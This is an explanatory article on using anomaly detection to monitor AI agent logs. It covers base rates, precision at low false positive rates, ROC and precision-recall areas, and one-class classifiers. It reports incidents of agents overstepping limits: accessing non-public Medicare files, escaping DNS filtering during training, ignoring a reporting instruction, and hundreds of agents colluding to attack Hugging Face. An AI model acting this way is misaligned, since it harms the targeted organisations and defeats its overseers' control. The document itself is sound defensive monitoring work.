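# Anomaly detection for unusual model outputs and agent actions when almost all behaviour is normal

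## What counts as an anomaly in a log of model outputs and agent actions?

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ markedly from what is normal in a dataset. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, manufacturers to find faulty parts, and network administrators to find intruders. The first formal definitions of "discordant observations" date from the nineteenth century, and in 1986 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed using anomaly detection to find intrusions into computer systems. An ordinary classifier needs examples of every class it is meant to recognise, but abnormal examples are scarce, hard to collect, or of kinds nobody has seen yet, so an anomaly detector works mainly from examples of normal data.

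Companies that run AI systems now have this problem with their own logs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text. An agent is a language model that also takes actions, such as running commands, opening files and sending messages, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The logs are far too large for people to read. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

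Nearly all logged outputs and actions are ordinary. The technology news site IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is at most one alert in ten thousand sessions, not counting any cases the monitor missed. OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, but this is reassuring only about cases conspicuous enough for a person to notice.

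Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 differ in what the agent did and how quickly it was detected. In June, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). It found the breach through a retrospective review of billions of runs (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In September, an agent in a training run got past the filtering of DNS, the internet's directory of site names, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation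 of its most capable models after the incident (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

### From a log entry to an alarm

A record in such a log may be a single output, a single tool call (a request from the agent to an outside program, such as a search engine or a file system) or a whole trajectory. A trajectory is the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and results from an agent's work on one task. The choice of unit determines what a detector can find. Agents often make errors in intermediate steps, as *TrajAD* (2026) points out, while the usual checks verify the final output or filter tool calls one at a time. Checking the final output can miss a bad step that was followed by a sound answer, and filtering calls one at a time can miss a permissible call made at the wrong moment.

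Not everyone who monitors an agent has the full trajectory, since the developer may keep the prompts and the model's reasoning confidential. *TraceAegis* (2025) therefore relies on what an operator can collect at the network gateway through which the tool calls pass: each tool's input and output, and the order of the calls. This lets outsiders use the method, but these records don't show an anomaly that appears only in the agent's reasoning.

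Most detectors need numbers, so the next step turns the record into a vector. The vector can be a list of counts, such as how often the agent used each tool. More often now it is an embedding, which a neural network computes to represent a text or an action, usually giving similar texts nearby vectors. This conversion can lose information. A common way to represent a trajectory is to average the embeddings of its steps, but Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, objects that averaging dilutes the anomalous ones. If one step out of n lies a distance d from its normal position, the average moves by only d/n, which is 2% of d in a trajectory of 50 steps.

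The detector then computes an anomaly score for the vector, with higher values meaning more unusual. The operator sets a threshold, and any record that scores above it raises an alarm. Three quantities describe the result:

- The false positive rate, α, is the fraction of normal records that raise an alarm.
- The detection rate, or recall, is the fraction of abnormal records that raise one.
- Precision is the fraction of alarms that are abnormal records.

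Lowering the threshold never decreases the first two. A high α is tolerable when a missed case would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, but hard to tolerate when there is a lot of data. Both conditions apply to agent logs.

### Low probability under normal behaviour

"Unusual" needs a precise meaning before anyone can compute a score for it. The standard one is probabilistic. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from the distribution that governs normal behaviour in a given application, here written P0, with density p0(x). An anomaly is a record in a region where that density is low:

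A = { x : p0(x) ≤ τ }

Here τ is a cut-off small enough that normal behaviour rarely falls in A. The complement of A, where the density exceeds τ, is a density level set. For any α, there is a smallest region that holds at least a fraction 1 − α of normal records, and a detector that flags only records outside it has a false positive rate of at most α. For a standard Gaussian distribution and α = 0.05, this region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96.

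The natural anomaly score under this definition is −log p0(x), which is high where the density is low. Any other strictly decreasing function of the density ranks the records in the same order. Nobody knows P0 for an AI agent, so the detector has to estimate either the density or one of its level sets from logged records.

The definition is useful only if normal behaviour occupies a limited part of the space of possible records. More precisely, the concentration assumption is that some level set holding most of the normal records is bounded and small in volume. The support of P0, the whole region where its density is positive, can still be unbounded. A Gaussian's support is the entire number line, yet 95% of its probability lies in a short interval. Anomalies need not be concentrated, and the region they occupy can be unbounded. How well the assumption holds depends on the system. The records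 of an agent that only processes refunds probably fill a compact region, whereas a general coding agent does so many different things that its normal records may lie as far from one another as from an abnormal one. Ruff and colleagues note the same difficulty in biomedical data, where healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients.

A detector also depends on an assumption about the abnormal records, even if its designer never states it. The distribution of these records, P1, with density p1(x), is unknown, but several classical methods implicitly treat it as uniform over the whole space. This makes p1(x) constant, so the density ratio p1(x)/p0(x) is large exactly where p0(x) is small, and ranking records by their rarity under P0 is correct. If abnormal records cluster, for example because many agents find the same loophole, that ranking may no longer be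 the best one.

A real log contains records of both sorts. If π is the abnormal share, the fraction of all records that are abnormal, then the distribution of the log as a whole is a mixture:

PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1

With π = 0.0001, a log of ten million trajectories holds about 1,000 abnormal ones. When abnormal trajectories are this rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The mixture also describes an unreviewed log that someone treats as normal and uses to train a detector. The abnormal records in that log are called contamination, and they distort the estimated boundary of normal behaviour.

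### Anomaly, outlier and novelty

In the mixture, "anomaly" can mean a record that comes from P1 or a record that lies where p0 is low, and these are not always the same records. Some writers therefore use separate words. An anomaly in the narrow sense comes from a process other than the normal one, an outlier is a rare instance of the normal process, and a novelty comes from a new region that normal behaviour has begun to occupy. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are the normal class. A dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty.

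In an agent log, a trajectory steered by an intruder would be an anomaly in this narrow sense. A legitimate request to repair a program in a language that almost nobody still uses would be an outlier, and the first week of trajectories after the company gives its agents a new tool would contain many novelties. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find all three, by looking for low density under P0. The distinction still matters to the person who reads the alarms, who should investigate an anomaly, do nothing about an outlier, and retrain the detector after a novelty. That person can't tell from the score alone which response is needed. Below, "anomaly" means any record in a low-density region, and "abnormal" refers to records from P1.

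### Types of anomaly

A point anomaly is a single record that is unusual by itself. For example, an agent that normally edits web pages might issue a command to switch off the machine's audit log. This is comparatively easy to detect because the command is rare in any context.

A contextual anomaly is unusual only under particular circumstances. Deleting a directory is routine when the task is to clear out temporary files and alarming when the task is to summarise their contents. The relevant density is therefore p0(x | t), where t is the context, and a detector without access to the task description cannot compute it. IT Brief New Zealand reported a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent instructed to report its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service, instead opened a pull request on the public code-hosting site GitHub. Coding agents routinely open pull requests, which are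 proposals to change a program's code, so this one was anomalous only because of the task's instruction.

In a collective anomaly, the combination of steps is unusual even though each step can be ordinary. Suppose that 10% of an agent's trajectories open a customer file and 10% send a message to an outside address. If the two actions were independent, 1% of trajectories would contain both. If only one in a million does, a trajectory with both is extremely unusual. Each step has a high density under its own distribution p0(x_j), but the sequence has a low density under the joint distribution p0(x_1, …, x_s), so a detector that scores steps one by one cannot find the anomaly. Advani makes a related distinction for agents' plans between a "wrong plan for this task", a contextual fault, and a "malformed plan structure", a fault in the sequence.

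Anomalies can also be low-level or semantic. Low-level anomalies appear in the surface of the data, such as a tool call with broken syntax or an output that turns into repeated characters. Semantic anomalies lie in the meaning. A well-formed database query that requests salaries instead of stock levels may differ from an ordinary query by a single word, which makes its raw text closer to normal than that of many harmless queries. Ruff and colleagues observe the same in images, where a dog with the right fur can be closer to a particular cat, pixel by pixel, than other cats are. A detector needs a representation in which the difference in meaning is large to find such cases, and obtaining one without labelled examples is hard. These categories can overlap with the earlier ones. The misplaced deletion, for example, is both contextual and semantic.

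### Unusual and harmful

None of these definitions includes harm. An anomaly score measures rarity, but people who monitor AI systems mostly care about harm, so it matters how much the two overlap.

Many unusual records are harmless. A detector with α set to 1% flags about one normal record in a hundred. These are the normal records it scores as most unusual, such as odd requests, text in rare languages, and poems pasted in by mistake. The deliberate tests among OpenAI's 1,000 alerts were also harmless, although they were real departures from ordinary use.

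Harmful behaviour can also be common. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that of roughly 1,200 agents that had made contact through an unsanctioned message board, 700 later took part in the attack. A detector fitted only to those agents' logs could well have classed the attack as normal and abstaining as anomalous. A detector fitted to logs from before the message board existed would have had a better chance of flagging the attack. Because rarity is always relative to a reference population, the operator has to choose which population to use.

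Papers also differ in what they count as abnormal. *TrajAD* creates abnormal trajectories by altering correct ones, so its anomalies are mistakes in the agent's work. *TraceAegis* focuses on security. A high detection rate for one kind of anomaly is weak evidence of a high rate for the other.

### What data the detector has

How much of this a detector can handle depends on the records available for building it. In the most restricted setting, the operator has only records they believe are normal, such as last quarter's trajectories after a review. A detector trained on them is a one-class classifier. Ruff and colleagues remark that people can rarely be confident their data is clean, so they usually have unlabelled data and assume that most of it is normal.

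There is often a second, more recent set of unlabelled records, such as this week's log. These records follow the mixture PX, with π and P1 both unknown. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024), a statistics paper, observes that without any sample of the contaminating records, detecting contamination reduces to two-sample testing, that is, testing whether two sets of records come from the same distribution. The test result applies to the log as a whole, and finding the records responsible is a separate task.

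In the most informative of the usual settings, the operator also has some labelled anomalies from past incidents, deliberate tests or investigated alarms. These are typically few compared with the unlabelled records, but they can improve detection considerably. Papers use the names for these settings inconsistently. "Semi-supervised" means a clean normal sample plus an unlabelled mixture in the flow cytometry paper, but unlabelled records plus a few labelled ones in Ruff and colleagues, so it is safer to state which records are available.

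Labelled anomalies rarely represent everything that could go wrong, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, and past cases cover only part of that. If they did, the problem would be ordinary classification. Work on unforeseen cases therefore makes the open-set assumption that future records may belong to kinds absent from all training data. The Medicare breach shows why this is reasonable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that it could be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. If so, nobody had a labelled example of one beforehand.

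## How many alarms are correct when almost everything is normal?

Precision, the chance that a given alarm is correct, can be tiny even when the detector is good. Let r be the detection rate. In a log of N records, πN are abnormal, and the detector flags πrN of them. It also flags (1 − π)αN normal records. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule for this case:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)α)

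Suppose a company's agents produce one million trajectories a day, of which 100 are abnormal (π = 0.0001). A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the abnormal trajectories and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms takes about 840 hours, a full day's work for 105 people.

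A higher detection rate would barely help. If the detector caught all 100 abnormal trajectories, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. The reason is easier to see when the formula is written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / α

The factor π / (1 − π) is 1/9,999 here, whichever detector is used, so r / α has to be 9,999 for half the alarms to be correct. With a detection rate of 90%, this means a false positive rate of about 0.00009, or one false alarm for every 11,000 normal trajectories. Such rates are attainable, since the OpenAI monitor that raised at most one alert per 10,000 coding sessions must have had a false positive rate of roughly 0.0001 or less. But any detector can reach a low rate if its threshold is high enough, so a low rate is useful only if the detector still catches enough abnormal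 records at that threshold.

Accuracy, the fraction of all records that the detector classifies correctly, doesn't show how many alarms are correct. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the 99.0% accuracy of the detector in the example.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the detector scores single steps or whole trajectories. Suppose it scores single steps with a false positive rate of 0.0001 per step, and each trajectory has 50 steps. If the errors are independent, about 0.5% of normal trajectories contain at least one false alarm, or roughly 5,000 trajectories a day.

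### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyses this problem in computer security. Its example is a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations that logs a million audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the abnormal share is 0.00002. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 0.00001 for 66% of its alarms to be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% would be correct. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive test for it.

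Axelsson also argued that even a small number of false alarms can do harm if the proportion is high. In his example, a security officer who received a hundred alarms a day, at most two of them for real intrusions, would soon stop caring about them. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

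He then compared his requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors all had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while some other detectors came close to meeting it. This part of the argument is weaker because the anomaly detection results came from a single study and the detectors are now very old. He also acknowledged that the base rate was his own assumption. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the test results or on that assumption. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching increase in intrusions.

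One response is to avoid acting on single alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies instead. Combining evidence can, in principle, raise precision a great deal. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 10,089 alarms in the running example, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. But independence is doubtful, because a strange but legitimate request is likely to trigger both detectors. The second check would then remove far fewer false alarms.

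### ROC curves and why a high AUC is not enough

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores at random. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that the ROC curve depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. The curve therefore stays the same whatever share of records is abnormal.

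That makes the AUC convenient for comparing detectors across datasets, but it also means that the AUC cannot reveal the problem of rare anomalies. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and abnormal scores follow one with mean μ and the same variance. The AUC is then Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An AUC of 0.99 requires μ ≈ 3.29. To get a false positive rate of 0.0001, the operator has to set the threshold at 3.72, which is above the average abnormal score. The detection rate is therefore 1 − Φ(3.72 − 3.29), or about 33%. On the million trajectories this gives about 33 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 25%. Other thresholds give different compromises:

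| False positive rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.002% | 21% | 21 | 20 | 51% |

For half of this detector's alarms to be correct, the operator must accept missing about four in five abnormal trajectories. Detecting 90% of them at the same precision would require an AUC of about 0.9998. These figures assume Gaussian scores. Real scores may have different tails, which could make the figures better or worse.

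The AUC does not show this because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. An operator with a million normal records needs a false positive rate below 0.0001, and that part of the curve can contribute at most 0.0001 to the area. Two detectors could therefore have almost the same AUC even if one catches every anomaly at those rates and the other catches none.

### Precision-recall curves and the dispute over their area

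A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, so it shows what fraction of alarms are false at each detection rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for using it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, then increased the negatives to 10,000. The ROC curves did not change, but at one point on a curve where a classifier found 500 positives, its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, and only the precision-recall plot showed this drop.

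They also re-tested tools for finding genes that encode microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules, on 111 real genes among 13,444 other candidates. The tool with the highest AUC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. Another tool had a lower AUC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106, so the two measures ranked these tools in opposite order. Both areas are better than they look, because a random classifier's precision-recall area equals the share of positives, which was 0.008 in this test and would be 0.0001 in the running example.

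Precision measured on one mix of records does not apply to a mix with a different abnormal share. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal trajectories, the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98.9%. The mismatch was less extreme in *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025), a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Its training sample had one lens for every 46 other galaxies, but the sky has about one in ten thousand. At 1 to 46, the same detector would have a precision of 66%, compared with 0.9% in the company's log. An operator who knows r and α can use the formula above to calculate precision for their own records, but a paper that reports only precision on an artificial mix does not provide those two values.

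Many researchers have gone further and concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is simply the better measure when classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Let T be the score of a randomly chosen abnormal record, α(T) the fraction of normal records that score above it, and q(T) the fraction of all records that do. They prove that

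AUC = 1 − E[α(T)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) E[α(T) / q(T)]

where E is the average over abnormal records. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by q(T). It gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few records score higher.

Their second theorem concerns a ranking mistake in which an abnormal record sits directly below a normal one. Swapping the two always raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. For example, if the day's highest-scoring trajectory is normal and the second is abnormal, swapping them raises the precision-recall area, computed as the mean of the precision at each abnormal record, by 0.005. If the mistake is instead at ranks 9,999 and 10,000, and 89 abnormal trajectories rank higher, swapping them adds about 0.000000009.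 Either swap adds 0.00000001 to the AUC.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the two areas should depend on where mistakes matter, not on imbalance alone. They recommend the AUC for comparisons with no particular use in mind and for uses where misses do much more harm than false alarms. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms do more harm and fairness between groups is not a concern. The fairness condition comes from a third theorem. Under certain assumptions, the precision-recall area gives more weight to improvements in the group where positives are more common. If coding agents misbehaved far more often than customer-service agents, choosing detectors by this area could favour better ranking among the coding agents and neglect the customer-service agents. The effect was clear in their simulations, but on four real datasets the results were mixed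 where the groups had similar shares of positives.

The belief they criticise is widespread. An automated search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, still calls the precision-recall area more informative and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. A medical guide, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), sides with the critics. It says that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation, and that it is usually lower than the AUC because the two measure different things, so the lower value is not evidence that the AUC overestimates performance.

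McDermott and colleagues are right about the areas, but their objection doesn't apply to the precision-recall curve itself. The curve shows the precision at a given detection rate, provided the test data has the right share of abnormal cases or the operator corrects for it. Their advice to use the AUC when misses do serious harm is harder to apply to agent logs. They assume that the operator will set a low threshold and accept many false alarms, but with a million trajectories a day, nobody can review that many alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve rightly gives weight to the top of the ranking, but it still averages over thresholds that the operator would never use.

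### Measures for rare anomalies

Evaluating the detector at the threshold where it will run is more informative. Evaluators can measure the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 0.0001. This rate does not depend on π, so the test set can include as many anomalies as they can collect, and anyone can later calculate the precision for any abnormal share they consider plausible. It is worth calculating precision for several shares. If the company had only 10 abnormal trajectories a day instead of 100, the precision of a detector tuned to make half its alarms correct would fall from 50% to 9%. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses a related measure, the highest recall attainable while the proportion of alarms that are false stays under a cap. This measure reflects reviewers' experience more directly, but it depends on π.

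The other suitable measure is precision within a fixed review budget. If the company's staff can read 200 trajectories a day, they read the 200 with the highest scores, and the evaluator counts how many are abnormal. With the Gaussian scores above, about 38 of the 200 would be abnormal, which is a precision of 19%. Precision cannot exceed 50% here because only 100 trajectories are abnormal, so it helps to report the share of those found as well. The AUC is a poor substitute. In tests of methods that predict missing links in networks, *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found that the AUC agreed much less with precision among the top-ranked cases when the data was imbalanced.

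An operator can set a budget without knowing π. *VAE-Inf* instead flags a fraction of records equal to the known share of positives, for example the top 0.17% in a dataset of credit card fraud. That works on a labelled benchmark, but the operator of a live log doesn't know this share.

### How much test data the claims need

Showing that a false positive rate is very low takes many normal records. If a detector's true false positive rate is α, the probability that it raises no false alarms on n independent normal records is (1 − α)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on α of about 3/n when there are no false alarms. For n = 30,000 the bound is 0.0001, which would still mean 100 false alarms a day in the running example. At a detection rate of 90%, precision could then be anywhere from 47% to 100%. A single false alarm in the test would raise the bound to about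 0.00016. To measure a rate near 0.0001 to within 20% either way, the evaluator needs about 100 false alarms, and so about a million normal records.

A company with a million trajectories a day has enough records, but nobody has checked that they are normal. At π = 0.0001, a sample of 30,000 contains three abnormal trajectories on average, and a good detector would flag them. Counting every alarm as false would treat these correct detections as errors, so a person has to read the alarms. Reading only the alarms is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, because the few abnormal trajectories the detector misses hardly change the count of normal ones.

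Abnormal test records are scarcer, and the resulting error is easier to overlook. If a detector catches 90 of 100 test anomalies, the standard error of its detection rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. A second detector that catches 94 may be no better. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take nearly 900 anomalies. This uncertainty has little effect on precision, which, with 90 false alarms a day, would be 48% at a detection rate of 84% and 52% at 96%. But it makes the number of misses hard to estimate, since the company could be missing anywhere from 4 to 16 abnormal trajectories a day.

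All these figures assume independent records. If the 30,000 normal trajectories came from running 300 tasks 100 times each, they would provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate tasks. The same is true of 100 test anomalies that are variations of five scripts.

The intervals also apply only to the kinds of records in the test. Axelsson describes an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detectors that relied on known attack patterns faced some attacks that were new to them, and their detection rates fell sharply. Their false positive rates did not rise correspondingly, but he suspected that this was because the ordinary traffic in the test resembled the training traffic. A larger sample of the same attacks and traffic would have narrowed the intervals without revealing either problem.

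Some operators have no test anomalies, so they cannot draw an ROC curve. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, offer a substitute that needs only unlabelled records. For each fraction m, their curve gives the volume of the region containing the fraction m of records that the detector ranks least anomalous. Smaller volumes are better, and a detector that ranks records by their true density has the smallest possible volume at every m. The curve resembles an ROC curve in which abnormal records are spread evenly over the space. It can therefore show that a detector fits normal behaviour tightly, but it does not give the detection rate for anomalies that cluster close to normal behaviour.

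## What can be learned from normal logs alone?

An operator can learn where normal behaviour lies from a log of normal records, but the log contains no information about the abnormal distribution P1. A one-class classifier estimates a region that holds nearly all normal records and raises an alarm for anything outside it. With enough records, the estimate can get arbitrarily close to the ideal region, although the number needed can grow very fast with the number of features. The number of abnormal records that fall outside the region depends on P1, so estimating it requires an assumption that can't be checked against the log.

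### The smallest region that holds most normal records

The interval from −1.96 to 1.96, the smallest region that holds 95% of a standard Gaussian distribution, has a length of 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95% but has a length of 4.08, and the half-line below 1.64 holds 95% and is infinitely long. The general name for such a smallest region is a minimum volume set. For a false positive rate of α, it is the region G that solves

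minimise volume(G) subject to P0(G) ≥ 1 − α

Volume matters because an abnormal record inside G raises no alarm, so the smallest region leaves the least room for missed anomalies.

The shortest interval is also a density level set. The Gaussian density is 0.058 at both −1.96 and 1.96. At the ends of the longer interval it is 0.086 and 0.026, so extending that interval a little on the left and cutting more off on the right would keep 95% of the records in a shorter interval. This works until the density is equal at both ends. In general, a minimum volume set contains every point where the density exceeds some cut-off τ and no point where it is lower, apart from differences of zero volume (Scott and Nowak, 2006, *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*). If the density has no flat stretch at exactly τ, the minimum volume set and the level set at τ coincide.

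Scott and Nowak recommend that the operator choose α and not τ. If a company records task durations in minutes instead of seconds, the density of each duration becomes 60 times higher, so a cut-off chosen for seconds is wrong for minutes. The smallest region that holds 99% of the tasks contains the same tasks in both units. (This is true of a change of scale, but not of every change of representation. Taking the logarithm of the durations would change the region.)

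When α is 0, the smallest region is the support of P0. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) traces the use of support estimation in anomaly detection to a 1980 paper by Devroye and Wise. A simple version draws a ball of fixed radius around every training record and flags anything outside all the balls, so a single strange training record makes everything within that radius count as normal. A level set with τ > 0 is less sensitive to such records, because one stray record among thousands contributes little density. It is also the only useful choice for a distribution like the Gaussian, whose support is the entire line.

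Estimating one such region can need less data than estimating the whole density, because a detector only needs to establish whether the density at a point is above or below τ. If the true density there is 50 times τ, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten still gives the right answer. Rigollet and Vert show that for plug-in methods, which estimate the density and then apply the cut-off, the accuracy of the region depends on how well the method estimates the density at points where it is close to τ. Elsewhere the estimate still has to converge to the true density, but it can do so far more slowly without affecting how fast the estimated region converges to the true one.

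### One-class support vector machines

Other methods find the boundary directly. The best known is the one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) introduced in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. It aims to find a "simple" region such that a new normal record has a probability of at most ν of falling outside it. The operator chooses ν, which is between 0 and 1.

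The method compares records with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures their similarity. This is usually the Gaussian kernel, exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for distant ones. Computing k(x, x′) is equivalent to mapping each record x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions and taking the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. A flat plane in that space can correspond to a curved or even disconnected boundary among the original records. The algorithm needs only the values of k, so it never computes φ.

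In the new space, the method finds the plane that separates most of the n training records from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ b − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the plane, b is its offset, and ξ_i measures how far record i lies on the wrong side. The origin is a sensible place to separate from because a record unlike all the training records has an inner product close to 0 with each of them, as the origin does. The solution gives the anomaly score

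score(x) = b − Σ c_i k(x_i, x)

and the detector raises an alarm when the score is positive. The weights c_i are at least 0, add up to 1, and cannot exceed 1/(νn). Records with positive weights are the support vectors, and the rest have no effect on the score.

Every training record outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, so at most νn records can lie outside, which makes ν an upper bound on the fraction of training records that do. It is also a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors, because fewer than νn weights of at most 1/(νn) each could not add up to 1. With 10,000 training records and ν = 0.01, at most 100 records lie outside the boundary and at least 100 are support vectors.

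Both bounds apply to the training records. New normal records can fall outside the boundary more often, because it was fitted to those particular records. Once ν is below 1/n, the maximum weight exceeds 1 and no longer restricts anything, so reducing ν further doesn't move the boundary. A company with 1,000 training records therefore cannot use ν to target the false positive rate of about 0.0001 that the earlier example required. It needs more than 10,000 records for that value of ν to affect the boundary, or it has to set the threshold separately.

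At the other extreme, ν = 1 forces every weight to be 1/n. The sum in the score is then an ordinary kernel density estimate, up to a constant, and the method ranks records by estimated density. Smaller values of ν concentrate the weight on fewer records, mostly near the edge of the normal region.

The width of the kernel matters at least as much as ν. If the kernel is very narrow, each training record is similar only to itself, and the boundary splits into small separate regions that exclude most new normal records. A very wide kernel produces a boundary close to a single ball, which may include large empty areas between clusters of normal records. An operator with labelled anomalies could try several widths and keep the one that worked best, but this isn't possible with normal logs alone.

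Tax and Duin's support vector data description starts from a different picture and often arrives at the same detector. It finds the smallest ball, with centre a and radius R, that contains most of the records:

minimise R² + C Σ ξ_i

subject to ‖φ(x_i) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The constant C sets the penalty for leaving a record outside the ball. Without a kernel, the ball surrounds the original data. With the Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, so the squared distance from the centre a is 1 − 2⟨φ(x), a⟩ + ‖a‖². A record therefore lies inside the ball exactly when ⟨φ(x), a⟩ is large enough, which is also the condition for lying on the normal side of a plane. If C = 1/(νn), the two methods draw the same boundary.

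### Classification against a reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed how to find a level set with an ordinary two-class classifier and how to evaluate the result without any examples of anomalies. Their method needs a reference distribution μ from which the operator can draw artificial records, such as a uniform distribution over a box that contains all possible records. Let h(x) be the density of normal behaviour relative to μ. If μ has a density m(x), then h(x) is the density ratio p0(x)/m(x). The level set is the region where h(x) exceeds a chosen level ρ.

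The operator labels the normal records 1 and the artificial records −1, then gives the two groups total weights of s = 1/(1 + ρ) and 1 − s = ρ/(1 + ρ). Under this weighting, the probability that a record at point x has the label 1 is

η(x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

The classifier with the fewest weighted errors predicts the more probable label, so it predicts 1 where η(x) > 1/2. This is equivalent to s h(x) > 1 − s, or h(x) > (1 − s)/s. Since (1 − s)/s equals ρ, the best classifier recovers the level set exactly.

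For the standard Gaussian, suppose the artificial records are uniform between −10 and 10, a range that contains almost all of the Gaussian's probability, so m(x) = 0.05. The Gaussian density at ±1.96 is 0.058, which gives ρ = 0.058/0.05 ≈ 1.17 and s ≈ 0.46. The probability of label 1 is then 0.87 at x = 0, one half at x = ±1.96 and 0.07 at x = 3. The best classifier therefore accepts the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which holds 95% of normal records.

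The weighted error of any detector f has a simple form. If α(f) is its false positive rate and V(f) is the fraction of artificial records it accepts, then

R(f) = (α(f) + ρ V(f)) / (1 + ρ)

An operator can estimate α(f) from held-out normal records and V(f) by drawing more artificial records, and can therefore use R(f) to choose a kernel width or compare two methods. In the Gaussian example, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has a weighted error of 0.129. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 has the same false positive rate but a larger volume, so its weighted error is higher, at 0.133.

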